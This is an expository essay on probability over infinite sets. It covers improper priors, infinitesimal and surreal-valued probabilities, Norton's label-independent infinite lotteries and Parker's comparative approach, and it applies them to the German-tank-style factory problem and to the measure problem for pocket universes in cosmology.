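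An infinite posterior can be useless for answering the main question. Taraldsen and colleagues consider one measurement x from a normal distribution with unknown mean and unknown standard deviation σ, under the prior density 1/σ. They ask whether the mean is positive, but both answers have infinite posterior weight.

Suppose x is positive. If σ is tiny, the mean is almost certainly close to x and so positive, but if σ is huge, either sign is about equally probable. The posterior gives each doubling of σ the same weight, so the answer depends on the range of σ:

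| Condition on σ | Limit of P(mean ≤ 0) as n grows |
|---|---|
| between 1/n and 1 | 0 |
| between 1/n and n | 1/4 |
| between 1 and n | 1/2 |

Taraldsen and colleagues sketch a rule by which one would conclude that the mean is positive whenever x is, using a sequence of conditions in which very small values of σ dominate. Other sequences are equally legitimate under Rényi's axioms, so the conclusion comes from the choice of conditions, not from the measurement.

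### A scatter of factories

Peter McCullagh and Han Han, in *On Bayes' theorem for improper mixtures*, justify the formal posterior without changing Kolmogorov's axioms. They interpret the weight of a set as the expected number of points in it from a Poisson process, which is a random scatter of points. The number of points in any region has a Poisson distribution, and the numbers in separate regions are independent.

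The flat prior can describe a random collection of factories that contains, on average, one factory of each size N from 2 upwards. The collection has no factory of size 60 with probability 0.37, exactly one with probability 0.37, and more than one with probability 0.26. Each factory reveals two of its serial numbers. The joint weights are now expected numbers of factories, so on average there are two factories whose larger revealed number is 60, and the same holds for every other possible value.

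The calculation has three steps:

- Before looking, the observer chooses a region of possible data with finite weight, such as a larger serial number of at most 100. On average 198 factories fall in this region.
- The observer records the serial numbers of all the factories in the region, but not their sizes.
- Given these records, the sizes are independent. A factory whose larger number is 60 has at most 120 items with probability 0.508, whatever the other records show.

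All the probabilities here concern the whole random collection, and they add up to 1. Only the expected number of factories is infinite, which Kolmogorov's axioms allow.

The region must be finite because the proof puts the recorded points in a random order and treats them as independent draws from the same distribution. With infinitely many points, no such random order exists, for the same reason that no ordinary probability describes a fair draw from all the integers. If each factory reveals only one serial number, the expected number of factories that reveal a 60 is infinite. No finite region contains that observation, so the method gives no posterior for it.

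The interpretation is less natural for a statistician with one factory. McCullagh and Han suggest that a proper prior suits a specific scientific problem, while an improper prior suits a generic class of problems that share a mathematical form, such as all the uses of a standard regression model. Each problem in the class has its own parameter, and the posterior describes the cases that fall in the chosen region, not an updated belief about a single unknown. To apply it to one factory, the statistician has to regard that factory as a member of an infinite collection in which every size is equally common, although real factories do not form such a collection.

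### Inconsistency under a valid formula

Neither approach removes strong inconsistency. In the example by Gelfand and Sahu, suppose Y is an unknown parameter and the analyst observes only the group. The event X = 2 has probability ½ for every value of Y and 2/3 for every observation. Calling these probabilities conditional explains why they don't contradict each other, but an analyst who bets on X = 2 at the posterior's odds still loses on average, whatever Y is. In 2007, Taraldsen and Lindqvist accepted that such examples remain relevant under their theory.

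McCullagh and Han also acknowledge that their method reproduces the classical posterior in a multivariate problem where that posterior is known to be strongly inconsistent. But their scatter helps to explain the conflict. In the example by Fraser, Monette and Ng, x is equally likely to be [θ/2], 2θ or 2θ + 1. Suppose the scatter contains, on average, one value of θ at each positive integer. The table compares two ways to choose a finite sample of cases.

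| Cases in the sample | Expected number | Expected number with x = [θ/2] |
|---|---|---|
| All with θ from 1 to 500 | 500 | 167 |
| All with x from 1 to 500 | 500 | 334 |

Sampling cases with x of at most 500 brings in many with θ between 501 and 1,001, all of which have x = [θ/2]. The posterior probability of 2/3 is therefore the right frequency for someone who selects cases from the infinite scatter by their data. In Heath and Sudderth's betting game, the master of ceremonies fixes θ first, so the right frequency is 1/3. Most scientific problems resemble the game, because the parameter's value is fixed before anyone collects data.

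Rényi's axioms also give no reason to prefer one prior over another. Weights of 2ᴺ satisfy them just as equal weights do. Taraldsen and colleagues accept this and call it a mistake to think that improper priors represent ignorance. The theory therefore makes the formula mathematically legitimate, but the choice of prior must rest on other arguments, such as symmetry or the average error.

### Doing without an unconditional belief

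In the factory, the only background knowledge is that N is a positive integer, and the flat prior defines no probabilities conditional on that. Describing every probability as conditional on background knowledge, as Jeffreys did, therefore does not settle the matter here.

The gap causes no trouble once the data have finite weight. If the larger of two serial numbers is 60, Rényi's analyst can say that N is at most 1,000 with probability 0.941, despite having had no probability for this event before. De Finetti's analyst, by contrast, had to start out certain that N exceeds 1,000.

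Decisions made before the data are collected are harder. Suppose the analyst has seen only the number 60 and has to decide whether to pay for a second one. That decision depends on what the second number is likely to be. Under the flat prior, each number below 60 has weight 1/59, and each number s above 60 has weight 1/(s − 1). The weights above 60 add up to infinity, so the probability that the second number will be below 60 is undefined. If N is at most 10,000, that probability is about 0.19, but the analyst then has to believe in that ceiling or average over several. Planning a study therefore requires the kind of prior belief that the flat prior lets the analyst avoid when analyzing the data later.

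### Counting evidence on infinite sets

In *Axioms for the Measure of Evidence*, Fiorillo, Choi and Gómez-Ramírez (2025) want to keep the unconditional probability and the uniform distribution on an infinite set. They define the evidence E(A) for a proposition A as the number of indivisible possibilities in which A is true. If there are infinitely many, E(A) is an infinite "hypernatural" number, which belongs to an extension of the whole numbers that obeys the usual arithmetic. The probability of A is E(A) divided by the evidence for all the possibilities together, and P(A | B) is E(A ∩ B)/E(B).

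For finite conditions, this agrees with Rényi's formula under the flat prior. But here the set of all positive integers can be a condition too. If its size is the infinite number H, each integer has the infinitesimal probability 1/H, and H such probabilities add up to 1. A claimed advantage is that only impossible outcomes have probability zero.

Fiorillo and colleagues present the axioms as a general way to find the one correct probability of any proposition. But the result depends on how one divides the possibilities, which the axioms do not specify. In their illustration, someone who distinguishes only two possibilities, that the sun will rise tomorrow and that it will not, must give each a probability of ½. In the factory example, one could likewise count either values of N or numbers of binary digits. They reply that a precise model of reality determines the possibilities, but they leave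 the derivation for several important cases, including a scale parameter, to future work.

There is also a problem with the counting. Their additivity theorem covers infinite collections of sets, and their first axiom is meant to give every set a size. Applied to the positive integers, these lead to a contradiction:

- Divide the integers into the pairs {1, 2}, {3, 4} and so on, and let H₁ be the number of pairs. Each pair contains one odd number, so there are H₁ odd numbers and 2H₁ integers.
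- Divide them instead into groups of one odd and nine even numbers, and let H₂ be the number of groups. There are then H₂ odd numbers and 10H₂ integers.
- The number of odd numbers must be the same both times, so H₁ = H₂. But then 2H₁ = 10H₁, which is impossible.

Standard theories of infinite whole numbers avoid this by allowing such sums only for a certain class of sets, but the 2025 axioms include no such restriction.

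Requiring additivity only for finite collections would remove the contradiction. If every set of integers has a size, rounding each ratio E(A)/H to the nearest real number gives a finitely additive probability on all sets of integers, with probability 0 for each integer. But Lauwers proved that the existence of such a probability requires some form of the axiom of choice, which Fiorillo and colleagues reject for infinite sets.

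## Infinitesimal probabilities and the rejection of additivity

A consistent uniform probability with infinitesimal values does exist on the positive integers. Wenmackers and Horsten (2010), in *Fair Infinite Lotteries*, construct one that gives every ticket in de Finetti's lottery the same positive probability and assigns a probability to every set of tickets. They avoid the contradiction in the 2025 axioms by restricting infinite sums, and accept the axiom of choice.

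Wenmackers and Horsten begin with what we expect of a finite lottery. All tickets are equally likely, every set of tickets has a probability, that probability is the sum of its tickets' probabilities, and renumbering the tickets changes nothing. No probability on infinitely many tickets meets all these expectations. De Finetti gave up infinite sums, and some renumberings also change his probabilities. Wenmackers and Horsten try to keep a form of infinite sums and give up only the expectation that renumbering changes nothing.

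### Turning a sequence of shares into one number

An infinitesimal is a positive number smaller than all of the fractions 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, and so on. No real number is that small, but one can construct such numbers by treating a whole sequence of fractions as a single number. The sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3, … is a natural candidate for an infinitesimal. After a thousand terms it stays below 1/1,000, and it eventually stays below every other such fraction too, but no term is 0.

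An ordinary limit would turn this sequence into 0. Wenmackers and Horsten use an ultrafilter instead, which is a way of sorting all sets of positive integers into "large" and "small" ones. Of any set and its complement, exactly one is large. The overlap of two large sets is large, and every finite set is small. The probability of a set A then comes from these steps:

1. For each n, calculate Pₙ(A), the share of the integers from 1 to n that belong to A.
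2. Treat two sequences as the same number if they agree at a large set of positions, and treat one as smaller than another if it is smaller at a large set of positions. Add, multiply and divide sequences term by term.
3. Let the probability of A be the number that the sequence of shares represents.

The sequence 1, 2, 3, … represents a number α, which is larger than any ordinary integer because the sequence exceeds that integer at all but finitely many positions. Ticket 7 has a share of 0 up to n = 6 and 1/n from then on, so its probability is 1/α.

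Among the first n positive integers, the share of even numbers is exactly ½ when n is even and ½ − 1/(2n) when n is odd. The ordinary limit is ½ in both cases. With an ultrafilter, either the even values of n or the odd values form a large set, so the probability is either exactly ½ or infinitesimally less than ½, depending on which set is large.

| Set | Share at n = 9 | Share at n = 10 | Probability if the even positions are large | Probability if the odd positions are large |
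|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket 7 | 1/9 | 1/10 | 1/α | 1/α |
| Even numbers | 4/9 | 5/10 | ½ | ½ − 1/(2α) |
| Odd numbers | 5/9 | 5/10 | ½ | ½ + 1/(2α) |
| Even numbers except 2 | 3/9 | 4/10 | ½ − 1/α | ½ − 3/(2α) |
| All numbers except 7 | 8/9 | 9/10 | 1 − 1/α | 1 − 1/α |

Rounding each value to the nearest real number gives a finitely additive probability that agrees with natural density, but it removes infinitesimal differences. Without rounding, removing one number from a set always lowers its probability, and the perfect squares, with a probability of about 1/√α, are infinitely more probable than any single ticket. The probabilities of finite sets also have definite ratios. Given that the winner is 7 or 8, each has probability ½, because 1/α divided by 2/α is ½. Rényi's system also gives these ratios, but it assigns no probability to the even numbers. De Finetti's does assign them one,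 but leaves the ratios undetermined.

### A different rule for infinite sums

An ordinary infinite sum is the limit of its finite partial sums. Here the partial sums of the ticket probabilities are 1/α, 2/α, 3/α and so on. These are all infinitesimal, and they have no limit, because subtracting 1/α from any upper bound gives a smaller upper bound.

Wenmackers and Horsten therefore add first and pass to infinity afterwards. Suppose no two of the sets A₁, A₂, A₃, … share a member. Only finitely many of them contain any integers up to n, so their shares at n have an ordinary finite sum. These sums form a sequence, and Wenmackers and Horsten take the number it represents as the infinite sum. For the single tickets, the sum at n is n times 1/n, which is always 1, so the total is 1. They call this property hyperfinite additivity.

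Wenmackers (2023), in *Uniform probability in cosmology*, relates the rule to Jaynes's advice to take limits last. A finitely additive limit first reduces each ticket's probability to 0, and adding these zeros cannot give the total of 1. The infinitesimal 1/α preserves how fast the probabilities went to 0, which is enough to recover the total.

However, the sum depends on more than the probabilities being added. The probabilities of all the tickets form an infinite list of the value 1/α, which sums to 1. The even tickets give the same list, but its sum is ½ or ½ − 1/(2α). The sums differ because the rule also depends on how quickly the tickets enter the sets {1, …, n}, which the individual probabilities do not determine. Under countable additivity, equal lists always have equal sums. The new rule therefore only partly preserves the idea that a set's probability comes from the probabilities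 of its tickets.

Using infinitesimal probabilities doesn't restore conglomerability either. When the numbers are divided into groups of one odd and nine even numbers, the probability of an odd number is still 1/10 given any group, but ½ or infinitely close to it overall. In Dubins's example, the agent now gives the fair lottery an infinitesimal probability instead of 0 after seeing the winning number, and still knows in advance that this will happen.

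### An infinitesimal prior for the factory

An infinitesimal uniform distribution can replace the flat prior. Its total is 1, so Bayes' theorem applies to it directly. Suppose the analyst has two serial numbers, the larger being 60. With a ceiling of n, the posterior probability that N is at most 120 is 0.508 divided by 1 − 59/n. Replacing n with the infinite number α gives a value that exceeds the formal posterior's 0.508 by about 30/α. The formal posterior therefore approximates a posterior from a genuine prior, with an error smaller than any positive real number.

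With a single serial number, the flat prior has no formal posterior, but the infinitesimal prior gives one. Under this posterior, the probability that N is at most 120 is about 0.7/ln α, which is infinitesimal. The probability that N is below a billion, or any other ordinary number, is also infinitesimal, so the analyst learns nothing useful about the size of N.

Strong inconsistency also remains under the infinitesimal prior. In the example by Fraser, Monette and Ng, the truncated and formal posteriors agree for any fixed observation once the ceiling is high enough. The infinitesimal prior therefore gives the event the same posterior probability as the flat prior, at least 2/3, although the event's probability given θ is 1/3 for every θ. The prior's total of 1 doesn't prevent this, because averaging over the observations requires the same infinite sums that break conglomerability.

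### Surreal numbers on periodic sets

Assigning probabilities to fewer sets removes some of the arbitrariness of the ultrafilter. Harris (2026), in *Discrete Distributions and Their Limit Theorems in the Surreal Numbers*, considers only eventually periodic sets. These are formed by combining residue classes, such as the even numbers or the numbers that leave remainder 2 when divided by 5, and then adding or removing finitely many integers.

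The surreal numbers are a number system that contains the real numbers, infinitesimals and a standard infinite number, ω. If A differs only finitely from a periodic set P with density d, Harris defines its size as

m(A) = d · ω + (number of integers in A but not in P) − (number in P but not in A),

and its probability as m(A)/ω. A single ticket has probability 1/ω, the even and the odd numbers both have exactly ½, and the even numbers without 2 have ½ − 1/ω.

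The definition doesn't use an ultrafilter. Harris proves that this is the only way to assign sizes to these sets that counts finite sets correctly, is additive, gives the whole set size ω, and gives the residue classes of each modulus equal sizes. The last condition settles how the sizes of the even and odd numbers compare, which otherwise depended on the choice of ultrafilter. One can impose the same condition on ultrafilters by requiring the set of multiples of every positive integer to belong to the ultrafilter, but Wenmackers and Horsten saw no convincing reason to.

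The drawback is that many sets have no probability, including the integers that begin with the digit 1, the primes and the perfect squares, because none of these sets is eventually periodic. Harris takes the idea of these sizes from a broader theory by Lynch and Mackey. That theory gives the squares size √ω, but it requires a further axiom, and its extensions need not be unique.

### What fixes the infinitesimal

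The choice of ultrafilter can change a probability by more than an infinitesimal. Wenmackers and Horsten wrote that it could not, which is true for sets with a density but not for the set of integers that begin with 1. Among the integers from 1 to n, the share that begin with 1 keeps swinging between 1/9 and about 5/9 as n grows. Some ultrafilters contain the set {9, 99, 999, …}, which makes the probability 1/9, and others contain {19, 199, 1,999, …}, which makes it infinitely close to 5/9. Wenmackers acknowledged in 2023 that finite differences occur.

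Wenmackers and Horsten accept that there are many resulting probabilities and regard them all as equally good descriptions of the lottery. They also point out that extending density to every set with a finitely additive probability is no less arbitrary and no more constructive. This is a fair reply to anyone who defends a particular finitely additive limit, but it does not help someone who wants the lottery itself to determine the probabilities. The construction also takes the integers in their usual order, and other growing sets would lead to other probabilities, as they do for finitely additive limits.

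The value 1/α is open to question even for a single ticket. The philosopher Alexander Pruss has argued that no plausible constraint can fully determine infinitesimal probabilities. He rescales the infinitesimal part of every probability, as Bottazzi and Katz describe in *History of Archimedean and Non-Archimedean Approaches to Uniform Processes* (2025). Doubling it, for example, turns 1/α into 2/α and ½ − 1/α into ½ − 2/α. The tickets remain equally likely, the probabilities remain finitely additive, and comparisons of expected gains come out the same as long as the gains are real numbers. So an agent's choices would not show which of the two probabilities the agent has.

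Bottazzi and Katz reply that the rescaled probabilities are "external", meaning roughly that they do not come from a sequence of finite models, so the main theorems about infinitesimals do not apply to them. In the lottery, for example, α tickets with probability 2/α each would have a total probability of 2.

This excludes the doubled values but does not single out 1/α. Suppose we build the probabilities from the sets {1, 2}, {1, …, 4}, {1, …, 6} and so on, with the same ultrafilter. The n-th set has 2n members, so each ticket has probability 1/(2α), and the infinite sum is still 1. Wenmackers and Horsten would answer that the set of positive integers has size α, so each ticket should have probability 1/α. But by the same reasoning, the set has size 2α under the second construction.

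Bottazzi and Katz also argue that real-valued probabilities have the same problem. They study a fair spinner, a pointer that can stop at any angle, and show that the usual assumptions about it never determine a unique model, whether its values are real or infinitesimal. Infinitesimals compare less favourably in the lottery, because they leave even a single ticket without a determinate probability. With real numbers, that probability has to be 0, and the disagreements concern infinite sets.

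Infinitesimal probabilities also change when one shifts a set. The set of all positive integers has probability 1, but adding 1 to each member gives the set of all positive integers except 1, which has probability 1 − 1/α. The same happens with any probability that gives ticket 1 a positive value.

Timothy Williamson used coin tosses to argue that such changes are unacceptable. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin once a second forever, and let p be the probability that every toss lands heads. The probability that every toss after the first lands heads is 2p. But both events are endless series of heads at one-second intervals, so they seem to have no difference that could affect their probabilities. If their probabilities are equal, then p = 2p, so p is 0 and not an infinitesimal.

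Bottazzi and Katz object that numbering the tosses by the ordinary integers already assumes the argument's conclusion. If we instead model a very long series of tosses by an infinite number H of tosses, where H obeys the rules of finite arithmetic, removing the first toss leaves H − 1, and the two events are no longer alike. This is a good defence of infinitesimals as a model of something large but finite, but it does not apply to a lottery whose tickets are, by stipulation, the ordinary positive integers.

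Benci, Horsten and Wenmackers (2018), in *Infinitesimal Probabilities*, include regularity among the four aims of their general theory, meaning that every possible event should have a positive probability. In the lottery, regularity rules out even modest symmetries. Suppose that exchanging 1 with 2, 3 with 4, 5 with 6 and so on changes no probability. The even numbers are then exactly as probable as the odd ones. Suppose also that leaving 1 alone and exchanging 2 with 3, 4 with 5 and so on changes no probability. The even numbers are then exactly as probable as the odd numbers above 1, so ticket 1 must have probability 0, which violates regularity.

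### Chances that survive every renumbering

The philosopher John Norton thinks a fair lottery requires far more symmetry than this, and that the laws of probability must be given up where they conflict with it. In *Infinite Lottery Machines*, a chapter of his book on inductive inference, he argues that a fair lottery must have a property he calls label independence, which means that every true statement about the chances remains true however one rearranges the numbers on the tickets. Fair dice have this property. In an example from *How to Build an Infinite Lottery Machine* (Norton 2017), a die lands on 1, 3 or 5 about three times as often as on 2, and this stays true if someone rearranges the numbers on its faces.

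On an infinite set of tickets, label independence contradicts finite additivity:

- Exchanging 1 with 2, 3 with 4 and so on turns the even numbers into the odd ones. The two sets therefore have the same chance c, and additivity requires 2c = 1.
- Within each block of four integers, moving every number one place along and the last to the front turns each residue class modulo 4 into the next. The four classes therefore have equal chances, which must add up to 1.
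- Renumbering 2 as 4, 4 as 8, 6 as 12 and so on, and giving the odd tickets the remaining numbers 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7, … in order, turns the even numbers into the multiples of 4. These two sets therefore also have the same chance, so 4c = 1.

No number satisfies both equations. Infinitesimals don't help, because the argument uses only finite sums. Pruss (2020) notes in *Label independence and lotteries* that the contradiction arises if even one infinite set with an infinite complement has a probability.

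One could therefore refuse to give such sets any probability. Pruss (2022), in *Probability for truly fair infinite lotteries*, attributes this proposal to the philosopher Peter van Inwagen. Under it, every finite set has probability 0, every set that leaves out only finitely many tickets has probability 1, and no other set, such as the even numbers, has a probability. Pruss proves that this is the only real-valued, finitely additive probability that stays the same however the tickets are renumbered, apart from a trivial one defined only for the empty set and the whole set.

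Norton prefers to give every set a chance and let additivity fail. The chance of a set depends only on how many tickets it contains and how many it leaves out. A set of n tickets has chance Vₙ, a set that leaves out n tickets has chance V₋ₙ, and every infinite set with an infinite complement has the same chance, V∞. These values are not numbers, but they have an order:

V₀ < V₁ < V₂ < … < V∞ < … < V₋₂ < V₋₁ < V₋₀.

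Wenmackers compares this scheme with finitely additive probabilities, infinitesimal probabilities and measures with an infinite total. The table applies all four approaches to the same lottery, with density as the finitely additive probability.

| Winning ticket | Finitely additive | Infinitesimal | Counting measure | Norton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 1/α | 1 | V₁ |
| 1 to 100 | 0 | 100/α | 100 | V₁₀₀ |
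| A multiple of 4 | ¼ | ¼ or infinitely close to it | ∞ | V∞ |
| An even number | ½ | ½ or infinitely close to it | ∞ | V∞ |
| Any except 7 | 1 | 1 − 1/α | ∞ | V₋₁ |

To connect these chances with expectations, Norton adds a rule that outcomes with chance Vₙ generally do not happen, outcomes with chance V₋ₙ generally do, and those with chance V∞ are "as likely as not". So one should expect the winning number to exceed a quadrillion, or any other number one names. De Finetti's probabilities lead to the same expectation.

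The two theories disagree about repeated draws. If even numbers have probability ½ and multiples of 4 have probability ¼, about twice as many even numbers as multiples of 4 should turn up in the long run. On Norton's theory, a series of draws is as likely to contain any given number of even numbers as the same number of multiples of 4. Ten draws are as likely to all produce powers of 10 as to all produce even numbers. Given a further assumption about how infinite sets of outcomes compare with finite ones, ten identical results are more likely than ten results below a billion. Norton doesn't regard these consequences as objections, because he thinks an unfamiliar kind of chance will have unfamiliar consequences.

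### Whether fairness requires so much

Norton argues that anyone who keeps additivity has changed the problem. Giving the even numbers probability ½ and the multiples of 4 probability ¼ requires preferring some numberings of the tickets to others, and a lottery with a preferred numbering favours some sets of tickets. The argument is convincing if the numbers are only labels assigned at random.

Wenmackers replies that a fair lottery on the positive integers needs only equal probabilities for single tickets. The integers come with an order, so using that order adds nothing to the problem. If someone says only that there are infinitely many tickets, the problem is incomplete, as it would be for a fair finite lottery with an unspecified number of tickets. In the finite case, we would try to find out how many tickets there were rather than give up probability theory.

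Ordinary continuous distributions fail label independence too. A uniform distribution on the interval from 0 to 1 gives the lower half probability ½ and the lowest quarter probability ¼, although one can rearrange the interval's points so that the quarter takes the place of the half. Pruss accepts this and concludes that such a draw is not truly fair either, because it depends on the structure of the real numbers. But then many well-understood random processes are not truly fair, and that is no reason to doubt their probabilities.

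In the factory, N is a quantity, not a label, so the analyst has no reason to require that every renumbering leave the chances unchanged. Counting measure has this property anyway, because renumbering never changes how many members a set has. Norton's argument is therefore not an objection to the flat prior as an infinite measure. He allows Vₙ = n and V∞ = ∞ in some physical cases, and the chances within any finite set then behave like ordinary probabilities.

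It is also unclear whether anything could work as a label-independent lottery. Norton imagines a flea that jumps along a finite row of cells and may stop in any of them. With ten cells, it stops in the first with probability 1/10, in the second with probability 1/9 if it gets that far, and so on, so that every cell is equally likely. As the number of cells grows, the probability of stopping in any particular cell goes to 0, and in the limit the flea never stops. The limit of these fair finite lotteries is therefore a machine that produces no winner. Norton's best candidate for a working machine uses infinitely many coin tosses, and ordinary probability theory assigns no probability even to the event that it succeeds.

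### Comparisons without chances

In *An Infinite Lottery Paradox*, Norton and Parker (2021) disagree about which of three claims to give up, since the three cannot all be true. The first is label independence. The second is that a multiple of 4 is strictly less likely to win than an even number, because the even numbers include all the multiples of 4 and infinitely many others. The third is that every set of tickets has a chance, and that any two of these chances can be compared. Norton gives up the second claim, and Parker gives up the third.

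*Comparative Infinite Lottery Logic* (Parker 2020) takes as basic the relation "at most as likely as", which holds between some pairs of sets and not others, and assigns no set a chance of its own. A renumbering that turns the even numbers into the multiples of 4 also turns the multiples of 4 into a smaller set, here the multiples of 8. The statement that the multiples of 4 are less likely than the even numbers then becomes the equally true statement that the multiples of 8 are less likely than the multiples of 4. This avoids the contradiction, which depended on the even numbers having a value that renumbering would transfer to the multiples of 4.

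Parker's comparisons are a better guide to betting than Norton's chances. If tickets on "even" and on "multiple of 4" cost the same, the first is the better purchase, since it wins whenever the second does and in infinitely many other cases. Norton's chances for the two are equal, so they give no reason to prefer either ticket. An advocate of Norton's scheme could say that we don't need chances to choose the first ticket, because the even numbers include every multiple of 4 and more. Parker answers that the chances would then describe very little of what makes one ticket better than another.

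The weakness of Parker's theory is that it leaves the even and the odd numbers incomparable. In a comment on his own post, Pruss distinguishes two kinds of invariance. Parker's relation is invariant in the sense that a true comparison stays true when both sets are renumbered. Pruss wants a set to be exactly as likely as its renumbered version, which would make the even and the odd numbers equally likely. Parker's theory gives no guidance to someone offered an even-money bet that the winning number is odd, although this is the question about the lottery that most people would feel able to answer.

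### Counting universes

Cosmologists have to choose between these theories because some of their models contain infinitely many regions. According to inflation theory, the early universe briefly expanded extremely fast. In many versions, this expansion stops in some places but continues forever elsewhere, leaving infinitely many regions called pocket universes, whose physical constants may differ. Physicists want to know what share of them resemble ours in some respect, such as the energy of empty space. If infinitely many do and infinitely many don't, the share is infinity divided by infinity. Alan Guth, who first proposed inflation, illustrated the difficulty with a random draw from the integers.

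The usual remedy is to apply a cut-off at some time t, calculate the share of pocket universes formed by then that have the property, and let t grow. This resembles taking limits over {1, …, n}, but the pocket universes have no fixed order. None lies in the future of another, so observers can disagree about which of two formed first. As Guth pointed out, different definitions of "the same time" give different shares.

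With rapid growth, the disagreement persists in the limit. Suppose that the number of new pocket universes doubles at every step and that half of each generation are red and half blue. At any late time, half of those counted are red. If another definition of time dates every blue universe one step later, the count at each cut-off misses the latest blue generation, which is about half of all the blue ones, so the share of red approaches 2/3. If the number of new universes per step were constant, the delay would make no difference in the limit. The doubling has the same effect as the tripling of records in the tetrahedron example, because in both cases a fixed proportion of the total always lies at the edge.

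Cosmologists have met a similar problem in estimating how probable inflation itself is. They often use a measure, derived from the equations of motion, on simple model universes. Its total is infinite because it gives infinite weight to universes whose space is almost flat. Gibbons and Turok (2008) treated all universes that can't be distinguished from perfectly flat ones as the same, and found that inflation was exponentially improbable. Carroll and Tam (2010) kept the nearly flat universes and concluded that almost all universes are nearly flat, so flatness needs no special explanation. Wenmackers attributes both results to the extra structure that each pair added to the same infinite measure.

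Finitely additive and infinitesimal probabilities both give usable numbers here, but only after someone chooses the cut-offs. In the example with red and blue universes, either theory gives ½ for one definition of time and 2/3 for the other. The infinitesimals also record how fast the shares converge, which no observation could detect. For properties whose shares converge, an ordinary limit would work just as well. An infinite measure without a cut-off gives ratios only between sets of finite weight, and most properties of interest belong to infinitely many pocket universes.

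Norton's chances need no cut-off, and Wenmackers thinks they suit pocket universes better than they suit the integers, because pocket universes may have no natural order. But any property that infinitely many pocket universes have and infinitely many lack is "as likely as not" under Norton's chances, so they can't be used as evidence for or against a model. Norton accepts this and advises cosmologists to stop looking for stronger predictions. Parker concludes that his own comparative theory is no more helpful, since nobody has a well-motivated way to compare infinite sets that do not overlap.

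Wenmackers is less pessimistic. The physicist Paul Steinhardt compared the pocket universes to a sack of infinitely many pennies and quarters, which one can arrange with either one or ten pennies to every quarter. Wenmackers objects that both arrangements require looking at a coin before deciding where to put it. Drawing coins blindly would give a sequence with an acceptable long-run share of each coin. This rules out many artificial orders, but it assumes that a blind draw from an infinite sack is possible. Norton doubts that any amount of shaking would bring the distant contents of such a container within reach.

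Wenmackers also suggests considering every reasonable cut-off and reporting the range of probabilities they allow. If the range is narrow, the model makes a prediction that does not depend on an arbitrary choice. In the example, if different definitions of time can shift the blue universes by at most one step in either direction, the probability of red lies between 1/3 and 2/3. If they can shift them by up to ten steps, it lies between about 0.001 and 0.999, and the model predicts almost nothing about colour.
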